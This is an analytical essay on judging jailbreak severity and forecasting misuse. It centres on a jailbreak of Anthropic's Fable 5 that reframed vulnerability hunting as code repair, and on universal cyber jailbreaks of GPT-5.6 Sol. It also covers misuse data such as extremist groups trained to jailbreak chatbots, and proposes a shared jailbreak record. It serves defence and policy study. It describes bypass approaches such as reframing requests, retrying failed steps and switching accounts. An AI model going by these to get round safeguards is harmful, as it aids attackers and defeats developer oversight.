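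This argument depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Getting past a safeguard for one kind of request doesn't necessarily unlock everything the safeguard blocks. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, and that its most notable ability was to find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The Amazon technique, as Moussouris describes it, didn't unlock that ability.

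The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Axios reports that the administration had already threatened export controls over the suspected use. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had ended the telecom's access without any such threat. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

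The order is therefore weak evidence of how severe the government thought the jailbreak was. An export control makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily.

### How the safety margin works

Because of the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers, a jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything dangerous.

Suppose every request has a danger level from 0 to 100, and real danger begins at 70. Because classifiers make mistakes and attackers disguise their requests, Anthropic might block anything that appears to be at 40 or above, which leaves a margin of 30.

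Suppose someone finds a wording that makes any request look 15 points safer. A request at 50 looks like a 35 and gets through, but it was never dangerous. A request at 75 looks like a 60, so the classifier still blocks it. To get any dangerous request through, the attacker needs a wording that makes it look more than 30 points safer. Without the margin, 15 points would have been enough to get the request at 75 through.

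With this protection, the classifier also blocks honest users' undisguised requests between 40 and 70. The example assumes that a disguise works equally well on every request, but presenting a search for flaws as a repair job might hide some dangerous requests better than others.

Anthropic places the Amazon technique inside the margin. Its list of what the classifiers should block, published after Fable 5 returned, supports this for most of the test. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counts as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can find counts as low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to place because exploit development is in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

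### The repair and its side effects

Anthropic's new classifier stops the reported technique almost every time. In the rare exceptions, Fable 5 may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

This fallback reduces the burden on honest programmers, who still get an answer. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same findings from the older model. The repair removes only the abilities Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8. That is sensible if those extra abilities are the real danger, but it would make little sense if the findings in Amazon's report were themselves too dangerous to release.

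The new classifier effectively widens the safety margin, but Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests it flags. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the extra false positives affect routine coding and debugging, which defenders do every day. She adds that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to put up with the filter.

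Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would hinder defenders, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block it. Without knowing the false-positive rate, outsiders can't tell whether the repair did more good than harm. Few people will notice if the repair interrupts one coding session in 10,000, but many security teams may switch to another model if it interrupts one in 20.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If so, government testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate. The public has only Anthropic's summary of these tests. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that, shortly before the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

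### What each approach would have advised

This comparison relies on hindsight. When officials acted on June 12, Anthropic had not yet proposed CJS, and FAR.AI had not published its estimates of what it costs to break each model.

A CVSS score would have been little help, because a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do could have received the same score as this technique. The technique worked over the internet and left Anthropic's own data and systems unharmed, so it would probably have scored 5.3, like the earlier example.

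CJS would have given a clear result only if everyone agreed on capability gain. Anthropic's tests imply a gain of zero, which makes the jailbreak CJS-0. A rater who gave it even one point for capability gain would have had to add the scores for the other three axes. The technique was easy to phrase, became public once journalists described it, and worked on more than one piece of code, although turning the output into test scripts took manual work. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore have raised the result by more than one level.

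An approach based on exploitation would have favored keeping Fable 5 online while Anthropic searched its logs for signs of the technique. No public account mentions a criminal using the technique, but the model had been available for only three days, too short a time to conclude that attackers weren't interested. The press described the technique while Fable 5 was offline, and Anthropic had a filter in place when the model returned, so nobody can now learn what attackers would have done with the technique if it had been public and unblocked.

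The decision tree for jailbreaks in the section on accepting, mitigating or blocking gives these results:

| Capability gain | June 12, technique still private | June 15, technique public |
|---|---|---|
| None, as Anthropic's tests suggest | Accept | Accept |
| Moderate | Mitigate if the jailbreak is broad, otherwise accept | The same |
| Severe, as officials feared | Mitigate | Block |

The middle row assumes that the filter disrupts a lot of legitimate work. All three rows treat Fable 5 as an agent because programmers use it to work directly on their code. Even on the officials' reading, the tree recommends a block only after the technique became public, and then only the smallest block that works. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests about code security to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. The order was based on nationality,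 so it did not allow this option.

The effort needed to break Fable 5 seems to have depended on the attacker's goal. The Amazon technique was very easy, since it needed only a change of wording, but reaching the most dangerous capabilities seems to have been hard. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0din worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, and the count doesn't show how harmful any of the jailbreaks were.

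On these figures, the suspension left users with models that were easier to jailbreak. That was justified only if Fable 5's additional capabilities made its rarer failures much more dangerous than the other models' failures. By the expected-loss formula from the same section, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm if nearly all attackers could get the same help elsewhere, while its many honest users lost the model for 19 days.

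### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears to have had a much more serious weakness. The UK AI Security Institute tested it over several rounds and reported jailbreaks so that OpenAI could improve the safeguards before the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its hacking ability.

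| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers | UK AI Security Institute |
| When | After public release | Before general release |
| What it unlocked | Finding known and planted flaws, and one exploit demonstration | A wide range of cyberattack tasks |
| Repair | A classifier for the reported technique | Fixes for the specific jailbreaks reported |
| Public access | Suspended for 19 days | Began on July 9 as a general release |

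OpenAI released the model after reproducing and mitigating the reported jailbreaks, although the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The government had already restricted GPT-5.6 in a different way. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), from June 26 OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of customers that the government had cleared. The reported reason was general concern about cybersecurity, not the institute's findings. The limits ended shortly before the public release. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios the administration had not given OpenAI clearance, because none was necessary. OpenAI later widened access for defenders, with safeguards adapted to their work.

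There are reasonable grounds for treating the two cases differently. The institute could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and the classifiers' decisions as it worked. An ordinary attacker can't see any of this and would probably need longer. OpenAI also had time to respond before the public could use the model. It reports that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself, so jailbreaking it might help attackers less than an equally broad jailbreak of Fable 5.

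These differences don't make Amazon's jailbreak the more serious of the two. A universal jailbreak that preserves a model's hacking ability is close to the worst case on any severity scale, and the institute expected to find more. Anthropic warned in a June 12 statement, quoted by ITPro, that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". GPT-5.6's release suggests that the government didn't apply that standard to the next major model.

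OpenAI's threat model also treats narrow jailbreaks as the lesser problem. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true if one failure ends the attack. With a 90 percent chance of success at each of 50 steps, an attacker would complete all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. But if the attacker can retry each step, 50 steps take about 56 attempts on average. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI noticing the failures and closing the account.

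The company tests broader attacks by measuring how much hacking a jailbroken model can still do. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, when the company used its best automatically discovered jailbreak, compared with 83.6 percent without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent at first and none after further fixes. This test is more useful than checking whether one forbidden request got through, because it measures what an attacker can achieve despite the safeguards. But the zero result applies only to that one attack, and the institute still found others.

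### Other models or the developer's promise?

The disagreement over Fable 5 is about how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic compared the output with what other models already offer, and the jailbreak was trivial by that measure. The argument for the order is that the output should be compared with what Anthropic had promised to block, which shows the failure of a safeguard that the whole release depended on.

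Comparing Fable 5 with other models is a better basis for deciding whether to withdraw it, because withdrawal protects people only if attackers lose a capability they can't get elsewhere. But the comparison is fair only if the other models produced the same results without a jailbreak. Anthropic reported matching results from other models but didn't describe how it prompted them. One of those models, GPT-5.5, had a universal jailbreak of its own, according to The Decoder.

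Outsiders can check a promise more easily, since they don't have to test every competing model. A broken promise can also be an early warning. If rewording a request defeats a filter in a harmless case, someone may find a rewording that works in a dangerous one.

However, judging a vulnerability's severity by whether it breaks a developer's promise penalizes cautious developers. Getting Fable 5 to examine the code counted as a jailbreak because Anthropic had set it to refuse a request that many models accept. If the model had never refused such requests, Amazon would have had no safeguard to bypass. Developers have a good reason to promise less if a broken promise can get a model withdrawn.

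The two standards overlap in Anthropic's published list. The promise already includes the comparison with other models for finding vulnerabilities, but it makes no such exception for exploits. The single exploit demonstration could therefore break the promise while giving attackers nothing new. Whether it does break the promise is debatable, because a script that checks whether a patch works may have to attempt the attack. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi makes the broader point that defensive requests involve much of the same work as offensive ones.

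A developer can use both standards for different decisions. A broken promise is a good reason to investigate, repair the safeguard and tell the government. Withdrawing the model should require evidence that attackers gain something they can't easily get elsewhere, or a strong reason to expect that they soon will. By this test, the public evidence about the jailbreak justified a repair but not the suspension. Officials may have had better evidence, especially about foreign access to Mythos.

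The most useful missing evidence is a test on harder vulnerabilities. Researchers could collect 100 that Mythos 5 finds and other models miss when nobody has jailbroken them, then try the repair request on Fable 5 with its original safeguards. If Fable 5 found two of the 100, Anthropic's low rating would look right. If it found 60, the request would have given users access to the capabilities that Anthropic had kept from the public, and officials would have been right to worry, even though weaker models could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report.

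The officials also feared that worse jailbreaks would follow. Assessing that fear requires different evidence, namely how often people have extended a minor jailbreak into a harmful one. FAR.AI's result counts somewhat against the fear, but FAR.AI didn't try adapting Amazon's idea to the model's responses, as a skilled attacker could have done.

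## What data would predict which jailbreaks are exploited

Nobody could check the officials' fear against past cases, because no public record tracks how jailbreaks lead to harm. With such a record, a developer might forecast which jailbreaks will be misused, much as EPSS forecasts which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. But EPSS was trained on data that security companies already had, and most of that data has no equivalent for jailbreaks.

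| What a predictor needs | Software flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE number | No shared list |
| Starting date | Day the CVE entry appears | Discovery, report, publication and repair may all fall on different days |
| Label to learn from | Sensors detect an attempt | No agreed definition |
| Unexploited cases | Most of the CVE list | Researchers' findings, many of them confidential |
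| Sensors | Monitors and decoys on many networks | Each developer's own logs |
| Features known in advance | Exploit code, vendor, number of references | Scattered across forums, test results and developers' files |

### When two prompts are the same jailbreak

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a month, using 900 different wordings but only 12 techniques. Tracking each wording would not help predict next month's attacks, because most wordings appear only once and attackers will use new ones. If the attempts are grouped by technique instead, there is nothing to predict, because attackers use all 12 every month.

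A workable list lies somewhere in between. One option is to put two jailbreaks under the same entry if a filter trained on variations of one also blocks the other. Peng and colleagues tested a method for blocking jailbreaks after seeing a single example, and it could do this sorting. The groups would depend on the filter, though, and a better filter might merge entries that used to be separate. Whoever keeps the list would have to preserve the old groupings so that people could still check past forecasts.

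Each entry also needs a model and version. Many jailbreaks known to 0din worked on Claude Opus 4.8 but not on Fable 5, so a forecast for a technique alone would mix vulnerable models with resistant ones.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

EPSS predicts exploitation over the next 30 days, which may be too long a window for a jailbreak of a leading chatbot. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 threads posted on underground cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week.

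If a jailbreak works for five days and investigators need three weeks to confirm misuse, the confirmation comes too late to help with that jailbreak, but it can still help with the next variant of the same technique. A forecast for hosted models should therefore cover groups of related jailbreaks and look about a week ahead.

Because these jailbreaks soon stopped working, forum users shared jailbreaks for open-weight models, which don't change after release. A monthly or yearly forecast would suit the open-weight jailbreaks better.

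### What counts as exploitation

A predictor learns whatever its label records. For jailbreaks, the label could mean any of these:

| Label | What happened | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone tried the jailbreak on a harmful request | The developer, if its monitor recognizes the technique |
| Bypass | The model answered instead of refusing | The developer, if it checks the answer |
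| Useful output | The answer was good enough to help an attacker | An expert who reads it |
| Real-world harm | Someone acted on the answer and hurt or defrauded people | Victims, police or investigators, often much later |

The choice can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, A is a famous public prompt, and B is a technique that one criminal gang keeps to itself:

| In one month | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
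|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 40 |
| Bypasses | 50 | 30 |
| Useful outputs | 5 | 25 |
| Confirmed harms | 0 | 2 |

Jailbreak A is 250 times as important as jailbreak B when measured by attempts, but B is five times as important as A when measured by useful outputs. Both would count as exploited under a yes-or-no label, which EPSS uses, unless the label required confirmed harm.

Developers would also need data on intent, because exploitation means use by someone who wants to do harm. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In a developer's logs, the investigators' conversations might look the same as a terrorist's. Developers could ask testers to register their accounts, but many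 independent researchers and curious users would not.

In his 2022 post for CERT/CC, Spring spelled out what each part of "exploited in the wild" meant in the EPSS data. A jailbreak forecast could be equally explicit from the start. For example, it might give the probability that, within seven days, someone who appears to intend harm will use a listed jailbreak to get a useful answer from one company's hosted models.

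The best outcome to predict is probably whether a jailbreak produces output that is useful to an attacker. Counting attempts is less informative because most fail or come from people who mean no harm, and real-world harm is rare, slow to surface and hard to trace to a prompt. But grading usefulness takes expert time, and developers would all need to use the same grading rules.

### Jailbreaks that nobody misused

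A predictor also has to be trained on jailbreaks that attackers ignored. Even if 80 percent of exploited jailbreaks use role-play, role-play predicts exploitation only if it is less common among the ignored ones.

Researchers' findings, such as FAR.AI's test results and submissions to bug bounty programs, could serve as a comparison group. But Gleave and Barton-Cooper explain that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require secrecy from participants, and Anthropic's rules cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, so outsiders can't use these submissions. A submission also doesn't show whether a criminal found the same jailbreak.

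The comparison must allow for how long each jailbreak was available. Suppose attackers exploit 2 of 100 jailbreaks that stay open for one day, and 30 of 100 that stay open for 30 days. The short-lived jailbreaks have a higher daily risk, 2 percent against about 1.2 percent, even though far fewer of them were exploited. Developers may have blocked them quickly because they were attractive to attackers.

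### Features known in advance

Plausible features include how many models a jailbreak affects, how often it works, how much skill it takes, whether it is public, and its capability gain. Each value must date from before the misuse. If reviewers raise a jailbreak's CJS level after learning that criminals use it, a predictor trained on the final level will seem very accurate in tests, because the level already reflects the misuse it is supposed to predict. Data collectors should save each rating with its date.

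Public attention is an obvious candidate because it was so useful in EPSS, but it may be less informative here, since it might predict attempts well but harm poorly. Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but very little discussion of whether they were useful. People mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

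### What developers' misuse reports contain

Developers are best placed to see what people ask their models, and they publish some of what they find. The largest published set of cases comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and summarized each one's activity. It extracted 13,873 actions from these summaries and matched them to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. It also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100.

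The 832 accounts are enough for useful statistics about attackers, but they are much less useful for predicting jailbreaks, because ATT&CK describes what attackers do to their targets, such as stealing passwords, and doesn't record how they got a model to help. They are also only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, so they can't show how common anything is among banned accounts, let alone all users.

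Most other reports consist of selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, from surveillance to biological misuse. The company says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Anthropic (2025) also presented a few cases that the company had investigated in depth. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Google publishes similar reports. The companies' totals can't be added together, because a network may contain many accounts.

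A lot of misuse also needs no jailbreak. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running an influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, write code that automated logins, and tidy lists of usernames. There is little reason for a safeguard to block most of these requests. If a developer counted such cases as exploited jailbreaks, it would be training its predictor on malicious users' ordinary requests.

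Developers could probably produce better figures than they publish. Anthropic has used automated tools, such as Clio, to look for patterns of misuse across large volumes of conversations. It could use the same tools to estimate how many conversations in a random sample contained a successful jailbreak, which would supply the missing denominator.

### What outsiders can see

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database consist mainly of press reports of harm involving AI. They come closest to recording real-world harm, but news stories rarely include the prompt or the model version, and journalists prefer unusual cases.

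Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites a review by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. The increase could reflect terrorists finding AI more useful, the general growth in AI use, or police checking suspects' chat histories more often. Separating these explanations would require knowing the total number of plots and the number in which investigators looked for AI use.

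Forums provide much larger samples. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection, which Hughes and colleagues used, has over 100 million posts, and academics can access it under license. But the people who post there are mostly small-scale criminals and hobbyists, and the researchers deliberately left out organized crime groups and governments. They also acknowledge that the most effective users of AI may have reasons not to talk about it.

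The study shows that automatic labels for misuse can be unreliable. Hughes and colleagues had a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, sort all the threads by how people used AI for coding. About 80 percent of the 2,603 threads it selected were relevant, but it almost always misidentified the kind of use they described. The selection also gave a misleading picture of the forums, because it overrepresented the behavior in the prompt and entirely missed more common uses that turned up in random samples. Newer models would presumably label more accurately, but a search for known kinds of misuse would still tend to find those kinds rather than others.

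Extremists also exchange methods in messaging apps. According to DW, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that fights online threats, saw extremists on Telegram share prompts and links to their chatbot conversations. With those links, a developer could check its own records to see whether the jailbreaks worked, which a forum post alone can't establish.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

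The most detailed outside evidence about terrorists comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 people. They said both of the group's main factions used commercial chatbots to work on explosives, identify captured weapons, plan operations and review attacks afterwards. They named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

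By their account, foreign operatives came to the group's camps between 2023 and 2025 with laptops and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak the models. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then set up AI units, which answered questions from the lower ranks. When a model refused, trained members worked around the refusal or asked the foreign trainers for help. They moved to another account if a company blocked the one they were using.

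This is good evidence that organized attackers bypassed safeguards during those years. It is weaker evidence of how useful the answers were, since the users themselves judged that. Former members described more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks, but the study doesn't measure how much AI contributed or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Some of the improvement may have come from the foreign trainers, if they also taught conventional skills.

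Predicting which jailbreaks are exploited would require details that interviews can't easily supply, such as the prompts, the model versions and the share of requests that the models refused. One former member told Juelich, "We used it a lot", according to ADF Magazine, but a developer can't calculate a rate from that. Sources also differ on the interview dates, with Small Wars Journal reporting that most took place in 2023 and 2024, and Juelich giving summer 2025 and early 2026. In either case, much of the use took place earlier, and the study doesn't assess whether the same methods work on the latest safeguards.

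The AI units also show why counting accounts can mislead, since one account may pass on answers to dozens of fighters and a unit may have accounts with several companies. Counts can also mislead in ordinary crime. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 212 services selling access to jailbroken models all ran on eight underlying services.

Forum users complained that jailbreaks soon stopped working, while former Boko Haram members described refusals as manageable. Both can be true, because a safeguard may stop a lone beginner who copies a prompt but fail against a group with trainers, several accounts and time to keep trying. A predictor trained on forum data would probably underestimate such groups.

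### Misuse that leaves no record

Monitors miss successful jailbreaks more often than failed ones, because a jailbreak that hides the harmful request from the filter may also hide it from the investigators. Suppose attackers use jailbreaks A and B 1,000 times each, and the monitor detects 90 percent of the uses of A but only 1 percent of the uses of B. The developer's records will contain 900 cases of A and 10 of B, and a predictor trained on them will rate A as 90 times more likely to be exploited. If the developer responds by improving its detection of A, next year's records will overstate A's share even more.

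The best remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor. Staff can review a random sample of conversations that no filter flagged, within privacy limits. Developers also learn of some cases from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, for example, lists partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

Even when misuse is detected, the account data may describe the victim rather than the attacker. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, attackers stole a company's API key, the code that gives its software access to a model, and used it for about three weeks. The account's age and payment history would have been the company's, so a predictor trained on them could have wrongly associated established business customers with misuse.

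A developer's logs may also show only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves the developer no logs. If better safeguards push attackers toward such models, recorded misuse will fall even if total misuse doesn't.

Attackers could also react to the forecast, as they could to EPSS scores, and changing a prompt is usually much easier than finding another software flaw. The Anthropic report describes a group that the company links to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A similar group could check its jailbreaks against public scores and revise them in the same way.

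Sharing the scores only with developers would reduce the problem, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the forecasts were accurate. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scores for each jailbreak once developers have blocked it. For jailbreaks that stay open, an outside auditor could check the scores in private.

### Estimating the cases nobody saw

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. It compares two incomplete searches of the same population.

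Suppose one monitor finds 60 cases of misuse and another finds 50, with 20 cases on both lists. The numbers are invented. The first monitor caught 20 of the second monitor's 50 cases, or 40 percent. If it caught 40 percent of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of:

60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The monitors found 90 different cases between them, so about 60 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that a case found by one monitor is no more or less likely than any other case to be found by the second. But both monitors will probably find the careless attackers and miss the careful ones. Suppose there are 500 cases, 100 easy to detect and 400 hard. The first monitor finds 50 percent of the easy cases, the second finds 40 percent, and each finds 2.5 percent of the hard ones. On average, the first would find 60 cases, the second would find 50, and about 20 would be on both lists. Those are the same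 figures as before, so the calculation would again give a total of 150, although the true total is 500.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the first monitor bans attackers before the second can notice them, fewer cases appear on both lists. The same happens if nobody realizes that two accounts belong to one person. If analysts miss five of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. A third list compiled by a different method, such as from police evidence on seized computers, can help reveal these problems. But the estimate still leaves out cases that no monitor could detect, including most private use of open-weight models.

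If reviewers check *n* independent cases and find no misuse, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. This estimate, called the rule of three, works because at a true rate of 3/*n*, the chance of finding no misuse in *n* checks is (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, or about 5 percent.

Suppose a developer accepts a jailbreak because it seems harmless, and reviewers find no serious misuse in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations that used it. The rate of serious misuse is then probably below 1 in 1,000. But a million conversations using the jailbreak could still include up to 1,000 serious cases.

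The limit is too low if reviewers overlook misuse. If they would recognize only half of the serious cases, the 3,000 checks count as 1,500, and the limit doubles to 1 in 500. The limit is also too low if the conversations aren't independent. If the 3,000 came from only 100 users, and each user is either always harmless or always malicious, the sample contains only 100 independent checks, and up to 3 percent of users could be malicious. The rule also doesn't cover future conversations, since a single new group that learns the technique could quickly change the rate.

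### A minimum shared record

Developers could fill most of these gaps by recording the same few facts about each jailbreak, whether or not anyone has misused it:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Group and variant, with any earlier grouping |
| Model | Product, version and safeguards in use |
| Dates | First known use, report to the developer, publication, block, and each change to the record |
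| Features at first report | Number of models affected, success rate, skill needed, whether public, and capability gain |
| Subject | A broad category, such as fraud, hacking or biological weapons |
| Need | Whether the model would have given the same help without the jailbreak |
| Furthest stage | None known, attempt, bypass, useful output or real-world harm |
| User | Registered tester, apparently malicious or unknown, with the reason |
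| Detection | Filter, random review, outside tip, police or researcher |
| Counts | Attempts and accounts found, and how many conversations the developer searched |
| Confidence | How sure the investigators are, and who checked |

Developers would probably most like to leave out the "counts" field, because it would let readers compare companies. Existing misuse reports also need this field most, because ten cases in a search of 10,000 conversations is a very different finding from ten in a search of 10 million. The "need" field would separate exploited jailbreaks from misuse that no safeguard tried to stop.

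The record can leave out the text of conversations. Full prompts are dangerous to share and may contain private information, so each developer could keep them and release them only to approved investigators. To make it harder to identify a person, counts below ten could appear as "fewer than ten", and subject categories should stay broad. Developers also need a way to correct a record that wrongly labels someone as malicious.

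Capture-recapture requires matching cases between companies, which is harder to reconcile with privacy. An independent holder could convert account details into codes using a secret key that no developer has, compare the codes, and delete the original details. Without the key, anyone with a list of email addresses could compute the codes and look people up. The method would still miss attackers who use different details for each account.

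An industry body could hold the records, and developers may trust it most, but it would find it awkward to publish figures that embarrass its members. A government agency could instead hold them and add police evidence, though companies and users might fear how else it would use the data. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Those figures would measure discovery more than misuse, but a clearinghouse could collect data on both.

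The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre already manages similar material and licenses its forum data to academics for approved projects. Hughes and colleagues kept their copy on an encrypted server and analyzed it using only local AI models. They also reworded every quotation and named no forums. A good start would be for developers to voluntarily send their records to a center like this. The center couldn't force developers to contribute, so its data would probably make the more open companies look worse.

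### What to build first

The most realistic first step is a catalog of jailbreaks with confirmed misuse, similar to KEV for software vulnerabilities. An entry might require at least a useful output, evidence of harmful intent, and confirmation by someone outside the affected company. The public version could list the group of techniques and the affected models without a working prompt.

With a catalog of jailbreaks that attackers have used, a developer deciding whether to accept or block a flaw could check whether it was known to have been exploited on another company's model. The catalog would also collect the labels needed to build a predictor. It would not itself predict exploitation, and because it would be incomplete, a jailbreak's absence from it would be weak evidence of safety.

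The next step could be a forecast for common, mild misuse such as fraud. A rough rule of thumb in statistics is to have ten positive cases per feature. The first version of EPSS had 16 features, so a jailbreak model of that size would need about 160 exploited jailbreaks, along with many unexploited ones. Several developers together might confirm 160 exploited jailbreaks within a few years. The forecast should then be tested on later data against the simple rule that attackers will use the same jailbreaks this week as last week. If it can't beat that rule, developers should just use the catalog.

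The most plentiful data may concern the misuse that depends least on jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made the most difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Much of the text this requires looks harmless, so the "need" field might remove a large share of the apparent cases.

A data-based forecast of mass-casualty misuse may never be possible, because there will hopefully never be enough cases to train one. Developers can count earlier steps, such as successful requests for help with dangerous pathogens, but nobody knows how many of them lead to an attack. For example, some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but their group's actual use of AI remained conventional.

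The alternative is structured expert judgment. Organizers ask specialists separately for the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a certain date, show them each other's reasons, and let them revise their answers. Organizers can also test the specialists on questions that will soon have answers, such as whether testers will find a universal jailbreak of a new model within a month. Poor performance on these questions is a reason to give a specialist less weight, though doing well doesn't guarantee good judgment about catastrophes.

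In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major attack has happened, consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it, and make nine falsifiable predictions. This is useful for deciding which safeguards to check and what evidence to collect now. But predictions about how the first attack would happen don't give the probability that one will happen. A developer needs that probability to weigh the risk from a jailbreak against the drawbacks of blocking it.

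Even when experts do give probabilities, the way the organizers combine them can decide whether the developer mitigates a flaw or accepts it. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of an attack through a particular jailbreak at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 4,500, almost entirely because of the most worried expert, while the median is 1 in 100,000. In the earlier epidemic example, mitigation was worthwhile above about 1 in 22,500, so it would be worthwhile using the average but not the median. The organizers should therefore publish all five answers with their reasons, and the developer should find out what the most worried expert knows before accepting the flaw.

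## Who grades jailbreaks and who sees the data

Expert judgment also depends on which experts a developer asks, and for most reported jailbreaks the graders are the developer's own staff. Graders can disagree in good faith because they know different things. A developer can see its logs and how its safeguards work. An outside researcher may have found that the same technique works on three other companies' models, and a government may know that a foreign group is looking for that technique.

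Graders also have different interests. A developer that gives a jailbreak a high grade may have to delay a product or answer to officials, while a high grade can bring money and attention to the researcher who found it. Anthropic and US officials, for example, disagreed sharply about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was.

Secrecy can change a grade too. On the CJS scale, Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum score if it is public. A developer that has a researcher sign a nondisclosure agreement can therefore lower a jailbreak's score without changing the model. The lower score is reasonable as long as nobody else finds the jailbreak. Outsiders can't judge how likely others are to find it, because they don't know it exists.

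### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking | Open program for jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No NDA and no payment; researchers may publish after coordinating the timing |
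| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty program for accepted applicants | NDA, even for jailbreaks the company has fixed |
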